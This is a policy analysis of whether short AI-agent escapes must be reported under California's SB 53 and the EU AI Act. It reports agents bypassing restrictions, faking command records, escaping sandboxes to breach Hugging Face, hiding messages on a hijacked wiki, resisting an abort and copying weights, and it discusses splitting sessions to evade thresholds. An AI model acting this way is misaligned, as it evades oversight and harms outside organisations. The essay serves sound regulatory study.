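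The draft would have covered brief episodes much better. Theft of model weights would have been reportable as soon as it happened. Hugging Face had to rebuild its compromised machines, which is probably damage to property, so that incident would have been reportable if one accepts that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The words "scheme, or course of conduct" would also have let the state add up the damage from a series of attacks. The only change from the draft that widened coverage was the reduction in the number of casualties required, from 100 to 50.

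Legislators made the changes in early September 2025, within days of the final votes. According to the committee's second analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, they were meant "to address opposition concerns". At that hearing the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration, according to a CalMatters transcript. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

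The record contains few reasons for the harm requirement. In a letter that the committee quotes at length, three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, that criminals or foreign governments might get hold of sensitive reports, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error. None of these objections explains why the theft of a model's weights should go unreported until somebody is hurt. The legislature could have addressed them by allowing short first reports and protecting them well, and the final law does both to some extent.

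### Did the Hugging Face attack qualify?

Nobody was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's elements in July 2026, when little was publicly known about the attack.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, outside investigators partly answered that question when they reported that some agents had faked records of their commands. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that this wasn't an attempt to subvert monitoring, because the agents were trying to fool a grader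 that didn't exist. The better answer is probably that it was, because a faked record misleads any member of staff who relies on it, whoever the agent meant to fool.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the wording supports them. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking.

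The remaining requirement is that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They observe that better hacking skills raise the risk of a catastrophe, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this attack fell far short of causing mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and arguably evaded their developer's control. These are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

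Whether the attack had to be reported depends largely on the baseline for "increased" risk, which the law doesn't define. If the attack itself had to make a catastrophe more likely, it probably doesn't qualify, because Hugging Face expelled the agents within days. The argument for reporting is much stronger if the attack only had to reveal that the risk was higher than people had thought. The head of Hugging Face found it "mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously, which suggests that at least some experts had to revise their estimates.

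The developer alone makes this judgement first. If it decides that an element is missing, it files nothing, and the state has no report from which to check the decision. Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem because the developer has to establish deception and increased risk before reporting, although reports are supposed to help people discover such things.

### What the state decided

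The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The San Francisco news site Mission Local, which reported his answer, doesn't say which element he thought was missing. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

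According to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, told Snow that the company was still investigating and that he couldn't yet give a categorical legal classification. He testified weeks before the report of the faked records. That report could have changed the answer on deception, though perhaps not on catastrophic risk.

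The legislators' background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also summarized their law incompletely. It describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception, the only category the attack could have fit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said the law's high thresholds left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

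California can also get information by subpoena. Its attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But an attorney general can investigate an incident only after learning of it, and in this case OpenAI had announced the incident voluntarily.

### A clock that starts at discovery

A California developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a shorter general deadline of 72 hours after becoming aware of an incident, according to the September analysis of SB 53.

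The 24-hour rule applies only once there has been a critical safety incident, and in three of the four categories that means somebody has already been harmed. If an agent got into a hospital's systems and was about to interfere with its ventilators, SB 53 wouldn't require a warning until after the first injury, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

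Counting from discovery is reasonable in one respect, since nobody can report what they don't know. But it rewards developers for looking less closely. Suppose that the law covered harmless breaches, and that three developers each have an identical one on 1 March:

| Developer | Finds the breach | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Watches its agents as they work | 1 March | 16 March |
| Reads its logs at the end of each month | 31 March | 15 April |
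| Deletes its logs unread after two weeks | never | never |

The first developer has the best monitoring and the earliest deadline, while the third has no deadline and avoids an embarrassing report. Anthropic found its incidents only because it chose to search its old test runs. A company that had not searched would have had nothing to report, even under a much broader law.

It is also unclear what a developer has to discover before the reporting period starts. OpenAI staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, which would have made a report due by 4 August. The company disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, so the deadline would not have made it act sooner. But on-call staff had known about the agents' earlier breaches since 27 June. If those had been reportable, a report would have been due by 12 July, while the agents were still inside Hugging Face.

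Even then, a report might not have helped the victim. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't mention companies whose systems an agent has entered. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving governments the power to warn vulnerable companies, which would make a short deadline much more useful.

Starting the 15-day clock on the day of the breach would be worse than starting it at discovery, because a developer that found an old incident would already be late and might prefer not to report it. A better rule would require monitoring and start the clock on the day a reasonably careful developer would have found the breach. The report should also give the date of discovery. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.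 Readers can infer that a developer that reported on time found the incident within the previous 15 days, but they can't tell how long the agent was out of bounds or whether anyone tried to stop it.

### Proposals since the attack

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company hadn't supported until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

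This wording would close much of the gap. The word "could" means that the developer wouldn't have to wait for harm, and there is no minimum duration. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, as would the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 collected a real company's chat histories. The message board of May and June probably wouldn't, because the agents were misusing OpenAI's own server. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around internal controls, but that would require developers to prevent such breaches, not necessarily to report them to the state.

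SB 53 already covers unreleased models if their training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the emphasis on unreleased models is slightly misleading. OpenAI's proposal would help with a model that has not yet reached that figure in training. But the main obstacle to applying the law to the Hugging Face attack was the kind of incident it covers. The computing threshold may be a bigger problem in other cases. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's witness at the August hearing, said that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model, and suggested considering a lower threshold.

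Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. He also found the company's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny". The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no change to the definition of a critical safety incident seems to have followed. The legislature did pass another bill, SB 813, on 30 August. It requires the state to certify independent organisations that can test advanced models by January 2028, The Next Web reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). These testers might find breaches that a developer had missed, but certifying them doesn't make any more incidents reportable. In late October legislators were still calling for "comprehensive" safeguards, Leathley reported in *California lawmakers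 call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026).

SB 53 requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, starting by January 2027, and Newsom's office has defended the law as designed to be updated. The review covers only which models and developers fall under the law, so fixing the definition of a critical safety incident will take a new bill.

In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. The paper describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while companies keep much of the responsibility for managing them. According to the paper, California will need to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents, and must decide how to triage it. The goal of generating evidence is a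 good argument against the harm requirement, because a law that requires reports only after injuries will generate very little. One of the writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the state emergency office, and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in how these questions are settled.

### Is reporting without harm worth it?

A report is most useful when the public can't see the event. If an AI model contributes to killing more than 50 people, the government will find out even without a report, but a harmless breach inside a developer's test system is very hard for outsiders to see. Arnold and Llerena would therefore choose incidents by how much people can learn from them: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary.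 "Unexpected" is a vague word to put in a statute, since a developer can always say that it expected the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena would let a regulator refine the details as people learn which events matter.

The reporting burden seems manageable if the duty is limited to breaches that reach outsiders. Anthropic's search found only about one such run in 23,500, and a single report could have covered all of them. A duty to report every breach of an internal rule would cover far more incidents, but those could be listed in the summaries that SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, on their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Industry groups called that schedule unnecessary, but adding a page about breaches would still take much less work than investigating them, which a careful developer has to do anyway.

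The complaint that 15 days is too short has some merit. Anthropic published its first account six days after identifying its incidents and had to correct parts of it in September. But that early account is also evidence that a useful first report is possible within the deadline. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports, and Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice while staff are still dealing with an incident.

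Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a description of how an agent got out may reveal a weakness that nobody has repaired yet, and a state office holding several such descriptions would be an attractive target for hackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about them. There are so few large developers that readers may still guess which one is meant. Secrecy also makes the reports less useful, because other developers can't repair a fault they never hear about. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws go further and restrict what officials can share about companies' internal use of models, which could leave an Illinois agency holding important findings with nobody to act on them.

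The most serious objection to a broader definition is that developers might test less. Under the present law, a harmless breach in a test has no consequences with the state, so a developer has little legal reason to avoid finding one. If every such breach had to be reported, a company that tested thoroughly would look reckless next to one that ran no hacking tests and had nothing to report. Lindsay told the hearing that the lesson of the attack was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing", but a badly designed reporting law could discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum testing requirements, so that a developer can't escape the duty to report by not looking for breaches. Without such requirements, a broader definition might leave the state knowing less than it does now.

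## Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", a term that covers more kinds of harm than California's "critical safety incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

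- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Like California's definition, the Act's definition of a serious incident sets no minimum duration. The closest it comes is the condition that a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible.

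The definition applies to two separate duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that manage power supplies or decide who gets credit. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The incidents of 2026 mainly raise questions about Article 55.

### An outage reversed within an hour

If an agent switches off a power substation and engineers restore the supply an hour later, the disruption is reversible, so it isn't a serious incident on this ground. The same would be true if the repair took a week. But an agent that corrupts the only copy of a hospital's patient records in ten seconds may well cause an irreversible disruption. The draft guidance's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore and damage to a substation that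 would take years to repair.

An effect is "irreversible" if people can't undo it, however short the action that caused it. The term therefore excludes some long outages and includes some very short actions.

The one-hour outage would still qualify on another ground if a patient died because a ventilator lost power. It may also be reportable under a different law. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that where a high-risk system is already subject to equivalent reporting duties under rules such as NIS2, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. The power company would then report the outage under the other law, and its reversibility under the AI Act wouldn't matter.

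Where Article 73 applies, the provider must report an irreversible disruption within two days of becoming aware of it. If it isn't clear by then whether the disruption is irreversible, the draft recommends an initial report. Engineers will usually know by then whether a one-hour outage can be reversed, but they may not know this for an outage that is still going on. Providers therefore have roughly two days to show that they can reverse a disruption. Restoring the service may not be enough, since during the hour the system could have corrupted records that nobody checks until later.

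### What the draft guidance adds

The draft guidance covers only Article 73, so it doesn't bind anyone interpreting Article 55. It is still evidence of how the European Commission reads the shared definition.

The draft treats an incident as an indirect cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form without the incident, even if a person made the final decision. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, if an agent spends four minutes in a password store and leaves a password in a shared folder, and a criminal uses that password two weeks later, the agent's access to the store is an indirect cause of the harm.

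The draft limits serious-incident reporting to systems used for their intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. An agent that goes beyond its limits doesn't clearly fit either case, because its provider didn't intend the behaviour and nobody misused the agent. It is probably still covered, because the draft lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. The same list includes "temporary system downtime", so even a short failure can be an incident, but whether it is serious depends on its consequences.

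A provider has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident rather than when the harm occurs. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline is counted from when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If the organisation using the system finds out first, it must inform the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours.

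The European Commission consulted on the draft guidance until 7 November 2025. In May 2026 its consultation page still offered only the draft, which has blanks where some examples should be, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The Commission had expected the reporting duty in Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but a later regulation postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, according to Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026). If the postponement covers the reporting duty, no provider has to rely on the guidance yet.

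### Commitment 9 and its deadlines

Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes this wording from Article 55(1)(c). Commitment 9 of the voluntary code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, turns it into a number of days:

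| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the (self-)exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| a death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

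The developer counts the reporting deadline from the day it becomes aware of its model's involvement. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer doesn't need proof.

Self-exfiltration is on the list, and no minimum duration applies to it. The code defines it as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. The copy doesn't have to run, survive or leave the developer's premises. The code also defines the items that follow "including" as the minimum a term covers, so a developer can't easily argue that a particular theft of weights wasn't a serious enough breach.

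The definition may be too broad. The word "unauthorised" applies only to other actors, so read literally, the definition would cover an agent that moved its own weights between servers at an engineer's request, which the drafters presumably didn't intend.

A more serious problem with the five-day category is that cybersecurity breaches don't appear among the Act's four kinds of harm, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own where they conflict. A lawyer could therefore argue that a theft of weights is reportable only if it also leads to one of those harms, such as serious harm to property. On this reading, the category would only set a deadline for breaches that already qualify. It seems more likely that the drafters listed the theft of weights because they considered it serious in itself, but the priority rule makes the narrower reading hard to dismiss.

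A developer who is unsure whether to report an incident has little reason not to. The law firm act legal says the Commission has made clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice.

The code's list of features that can contribute to a systemic risk also includes difficulty of reversal and "high velocity", meaning that harm can arrive faster than people can respond (European Commission, 2025). An episode that lasts only minutes may therefore be evidence of a larger risk, especially if nobody can undo its effects.

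### A copy deleted within minutes

Suppose a model copies its weights from secure storage to an outside server at noon on 1 March, and an automatic clean-up deletes the copy at 12:04. An engineer discovers the copying on 31 March. Under the broader reading of the code, the developer must send an initial report by 5 April. The duty applies even though the copy was deleted, and the developer would mention the deletion when describing its response.

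The report must give the incident's start and end dates but doesn't have to give the times. Both dates would be 1 March, so the AI Office couldn't tell from them whether the copy had existed for four minutes or eleven hours. Commitment 9 doesn't list the date of discovery or the first attempt to stop the model among the required information, so the report could omit detection time and recovery time too.

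The incident also stays open long after the copy is gone. Under the code, an incident is resolved only once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. If the developer did this by 30 April, its final report would be due by 29 June. If it took longer, it would have to send an update at least every four weeks. A four-minute episode could therefore lead to several months of reporting, which seems reasonable for a model that can reach its own weights.

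Most self-copying tests wouldn't count, because they use open-weight models, which take nothing from secure storage when they copy themselves.

If the clean-up had blocked the transfer before the model got access to the weights, the event would be only a near miss. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, and the developer has to mention them only as part of a pattern connected with a serious incident it is already reporting.

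### A short intrusion during an internal test

A short intrusion into another company also falls into the five-day category if it is a serious cyberattack. In one test run, Claude Opus 4.7 spent perhaps an hour or two in a real company's systems and collected its users' chat histories. Anthropic had identified the incident by 24 July, so if the code applied to the test, a report was due by 29 July. Anthropic made the incident public on 30 July and may have told the AI Office privately before then.

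This incident less clearly qualifies under the Act's own definition. The loss of private messages may infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the Commission's draft for high-risk systems would make such infringements reportable only if they interfere with rights significantly and on a large scale. A few chat histories at one company might not be enough. The duration of the intrusion would not matter under either text.

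The code might have required OpenAI to file a report before the worst harm. Responders found an administrator-level break-in after the server crash of 4 July. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due by about 10 July, a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI didn't yet know about any outside victim, so it would have had to recognise a breach of its own server as serious.

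The reporting deadlines are harder to apply to a much longer episode. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in 2026 and exchanged messages in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report, but neither has explained which obligation it was filed under, and the Commission won't disclose when it arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, and that misbehaviour without concrete consequences has "no obvious reporting clock". The two months of unauthorised messages may therefore have had no reporting deadline, even though a single access to model weights must be reported within five days.

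### The Commission's questions

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require safety measures, restrict a model's availability and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. It can use these formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

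It began using them within the month. On 26 August, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 AI companies had received requests for information about safety, security and training. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

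Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The reported plans concern only these two companies, although models from Google and Meta had also breached outside systems during tests.

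### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

All these incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting rules. He also argues that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of models already on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the attack. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese news site, finds the same gap in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

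Other lawyers disagree. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be, and notes that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models they never release to the public.

The mix of models in the attack gives some reason to think it was reportable. About 35 of the 700 or so attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If that model was already on sale in July, testing it was not pre-market research. The code requires a report even if a model's involvement led only indirectly to a breach. But under this argument, the duty to report would depend on which models happened to be in the test. If all the agents had run on the research model, OpenAI might have had nothing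 to report, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion.

The code's signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release. But the code is a way of complying with Article 55, so it may not be able to create duties where that article doesn't apply.

Exempting research makes sense because developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it. It is much harder to justify exempting harm to a company that had no part in the research. But the exemption, as Küsters describes it, depends on when a test takes place, not on whom it harms, so the Commission can't assume that an escape ends the exemption.

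According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, in which case the Commission wouldn't need to show that either company had missed a reporting deadline. But lawyers question whether the Act's duties to assess and reduce risk apply to internal tests.

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the code or in guidance on Article 55, how developers should report serious incidents during pre-release tests. He compares this to aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. The comparison is apt because developers run their most demanding tests of hacking ability before release, when a reporting duty limited to released models would not apply.

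## How five possible rules would sort the cases

No law in force clearly settles whether a brief escape by an AI agent counts, and developers have no agreed rule of their own. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and other AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour. Five rules are plausible:

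- Every crossing: any effect outside the operator's limits counts.
- Minimum duration: an episode counts only if the agent is outside its limits for more than an hour.
- Failed stop: an episode counts only if someone tries to stop the system and it carries on.
- Lasting effect: an episode counts only if some consequence continues after the system has stopped.
- Tiers: the operator logs every crossing, reports those that reach outsiders or leave lasting effects, and uses "loss of control" only if people try to regain control and fail.

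The one-hour figure is arbitrary, but it is close to the limits that some cybersecurity rules set for outages. The table applies the five rules to six cases. "Probably" means the evidence points one way but does not settle the question, and "unclear" means the public record does not settle it. "Depends" means the facts are known well enough, but people could read the rule in two ways.

| Case | Every crossing | Over one hour | Failed stop | Lasting effect | Highest tier |
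|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | yes | yes | depends | yes | report or loss of control (depends) |
| Malicious package, public for under an hour | yes | depends | no | probably | report |
| Research model that stopped itself | yes | probably | no | yes | report |
| Claude Opus 4.6's failed abort | yes | unclear | depends | yes | report |
| Self-copy deleted inside a sandbox | no | no | no | no | none |
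| Australian portal | probably | unclear | no | unclear | probably report |

The five rules give the same result only for the self-copy, which the researchers had asked for and which never left the machines they supplied. The minimum-duration rule gives a firm answer in only two of the six cases, although it looks like the easiest to apply. The failed-stop rule doesn't clearly count any of the six as loss of control, including the attack on Hugging Face.

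### Where the rules disagree

The malicious package was public for less than an hour, but the agent that published it ran for at least ten hours and was outside its limits for nearly all of that time. The result under the minimum-duration rule therefore depends on whether one times the package or the agent. The agent also obtained a security firm's login details, which would have stayed usable until the firm replaced them, so a lasting effect is likely but not certain.

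The Australian case is harder because people still disagree about what happened. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending obtained files from a government statistics portal. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's own code sent visitors to a page that needed no login, so the agent may only have followed the site's directions. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November suggest otherwise. According to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), OpenAI had told the agency responsible that its model found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The agency's security team then confirmed that the server had a vulnerability. OpenAI has also said that its models took actions it did not intend. This matters because the definition of a breach depends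 on the operator's limits, which the agent now seems likely to have crossed.

The length of the access is still uncertain. Information Age places it at "around 4-5am", so it could have lasted a few minutes or slightly more than an hour. The agent wrote a small test file to the server and read parts of some internal program files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Whether it left a lasting effect depends partly on how secret the program files were, since Martin found that the site may already have published some of their names. If a leftover test file counts as a lasting effect, almost every intrusion has one, so the rule would need to set a minimum size of effect.

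The failed-stop rule depends on what counts as an attempt to stop the agents, and whose attempts count. In early July, OpenAI staff repaired the server that the agents were misusing, but agents were back on the internet within two days. If the repairs were an attempt to stop the misbehaviour, the attempt failed. If only an order to halt the agents counts, OpenAI first gave one on 19 July, and it worked. In the Opus 4.6 case, nobody except the agent tried to stop it, and the agent tried eight times.

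Outsiders may also try to stop an AI. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's agents were using a dormant German-language wiki as a message board when a moderator noticed the traffic and began deleting it, and backup pages appeared in response. The moderator could not send the agents a command, but from the moderator's point of view this was certainly a failed attempt to stop them.

A more basic problem with the failed-stop rule is that operators can avoid a "yes" by never trying to stop the agent. Most of the "no" answers in its column mean only that nobody ordered the agent to stop, not that it would have obeyed. Incident reports also seldom contain the information needed to judge whether it would have. Only one of the 22 that Bouke audited stated whether the agent had any mechanism for stopping, and it did so because the mechanism had failed.

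The rule can also count events that the every-crossing rule leaves out. Bouke's audit includes a Palisade Research experiment on shutdown resistance, whose effects stayed inside the sandbox. An agent that resists shutdown there hasn't breached containment, but its developer has good reason to worry about control. A tester would want to record both kinds of event separately.

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on the Hugging Face attack, uses an even stricter rule. It counts a run as an incident only if the agent games its test, escapes containment, gains usable access, persists and goes undetected. If 100 runs get as far as usable access, half of those persist, and half of the persistent ones go undetected, the study counts 25 incidents. If better monitoring means that only a tenth of the persistent runs go undetected, the count falls to five,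 even though there were still 100 escapes. The rule is sensible for comparing safeguards, but it would mislead the public about how often agents get out.

### The case for a minimum duration

A minimum duration would spare people many trivial reports. Developers now search huge numbers of runs for incidents. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Reviewing the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken a person more than 150,000 hours. OpenAI is dealing with its most serious cases before lesser ones, such as agents spamming websites, and told Martin that it expected its review to take months.

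These figures support filtering, but not necessarily by time. Most of the 9.2 million transcripts presumably contained no breach, and somebody has to find a breach before timing it. A minimum duration would mean fewer reports for developers to write and regulators to read, but it would do little to reduce the work of searching the transcripts.

A grace period would also give automatic safeguards time to work. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors, which can block an agent's actions, reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in its incidents. If such a monitor had ended an attack after 40 seconds, it would be odd to say the company had lost control, since its controls had worked. A developer might hesitate to install monitors if every successful stop went on a public list of failures.

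This is a good argument for exempting episodes that a safeguard ended, but not for exempting every short episode. An agent may also leave after 40 seconds because it has already copied what it was looking for.

The best reason for a minimum duration is probably that it would preserve the meaning of "loss of control". The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Few people would apply that description to an agent that opened a forbidden web page for ten seconds. A minimum duration excludes such cases without requiring anyone to estimate damage or decide what counts as an extremely costly recovery. A few long episodes might also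 account for most of the time that agents spend out of bounds, and if so, a minimum would direct attention to them.

But some trivial crossings turn out to matter. On 8 May, four days before the first note on the message board, an OpenAI agent with a blocked task tried a forbidden route and failed, then made an unintended write that nothing prevented. Bouke, who calls this a precursor to the Hugging Face attack, would record it as a blocked attempt and a partial escape in the same run. A minimum-duration rule is meant to exclude such events, which is right for a definition of loss of control, but anyone using that rule to decide what to record would have missed an early clue.

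### What a time limit would miss

Agents can do a lot within an hour. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that agents in the Hugging Face campaign were running commands with full administrator rights on an outside machine 93 minutes after their first recovered action. Two days later, they needed only 29 minutes to obtain working production credentials. Most of their actions failed, but Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), drew attention to "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". A human intruder would need far longer to recover from thousands of failures.

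Shortening the limit doesn't solve this. The attack averaged about three actions a minute, and a single action is enough to copy a password. A limit short enough to catch a single action would exclude hardly anything, so it would do little to reduce reports.

The effects of an episode can also outlast the agent's access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. On OpenAI's own systems, they read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI would need to know about that theft whether it took an hour or a second. If a time limit counted the period until the last effect ended, nearly every stolen password would pass the one-hour mark before someone changed it, and the minimum-duration rule would in practice become the lasting-effect rule.

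When an alarm sounds, nobody knows how long the episode has lasted or will last. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* repeated AISI's statement that it had contained its incident within about an hour. That hour began with the alert, up to three days after the activity had begun. The case would be borderline if an official started the clock at the alert, but clear if the clock started at the first unauthorised action. And if reporting became compulsory only after an hour, staff who noticed a breach after ten minutes would have a reason to wait before reporting it.

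Agents or developers might also keep episodes just below the limit. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents on the German wiki kept pages that let them work out when their sessions were about to end. They had no reporting limit to avoid, but an agent that can track the end of its session could probably track such a limit if it knew of one.

A developer could evade a one-hour threshold more easily. If a company ended every session after 55 minutes and passed the agent's notes to a new one, an intrusion could continue for a week without any session lasting an hour. Adding related sessions together, as financial regulators do with repeated incidents, would close much of this gap, but someone would have to decide which sessions were related. A regulator would also find it hard to prove evasion, because ending sessions early is a reasonable safety measure.

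### Acting before anyone can classify

Staff can't know when an alarm sounds how long a breach will last, but this is a much smaller problem if they use one rule to decide when to act and another to classify the event afterwards. Fire crews, for example, respond when an alarm rings, and investigators decide later whether the fire was arson.

Somani and colleagues found that industry safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. People who wait to see how hard recovery is before responding may miss the period when it would have been easy.

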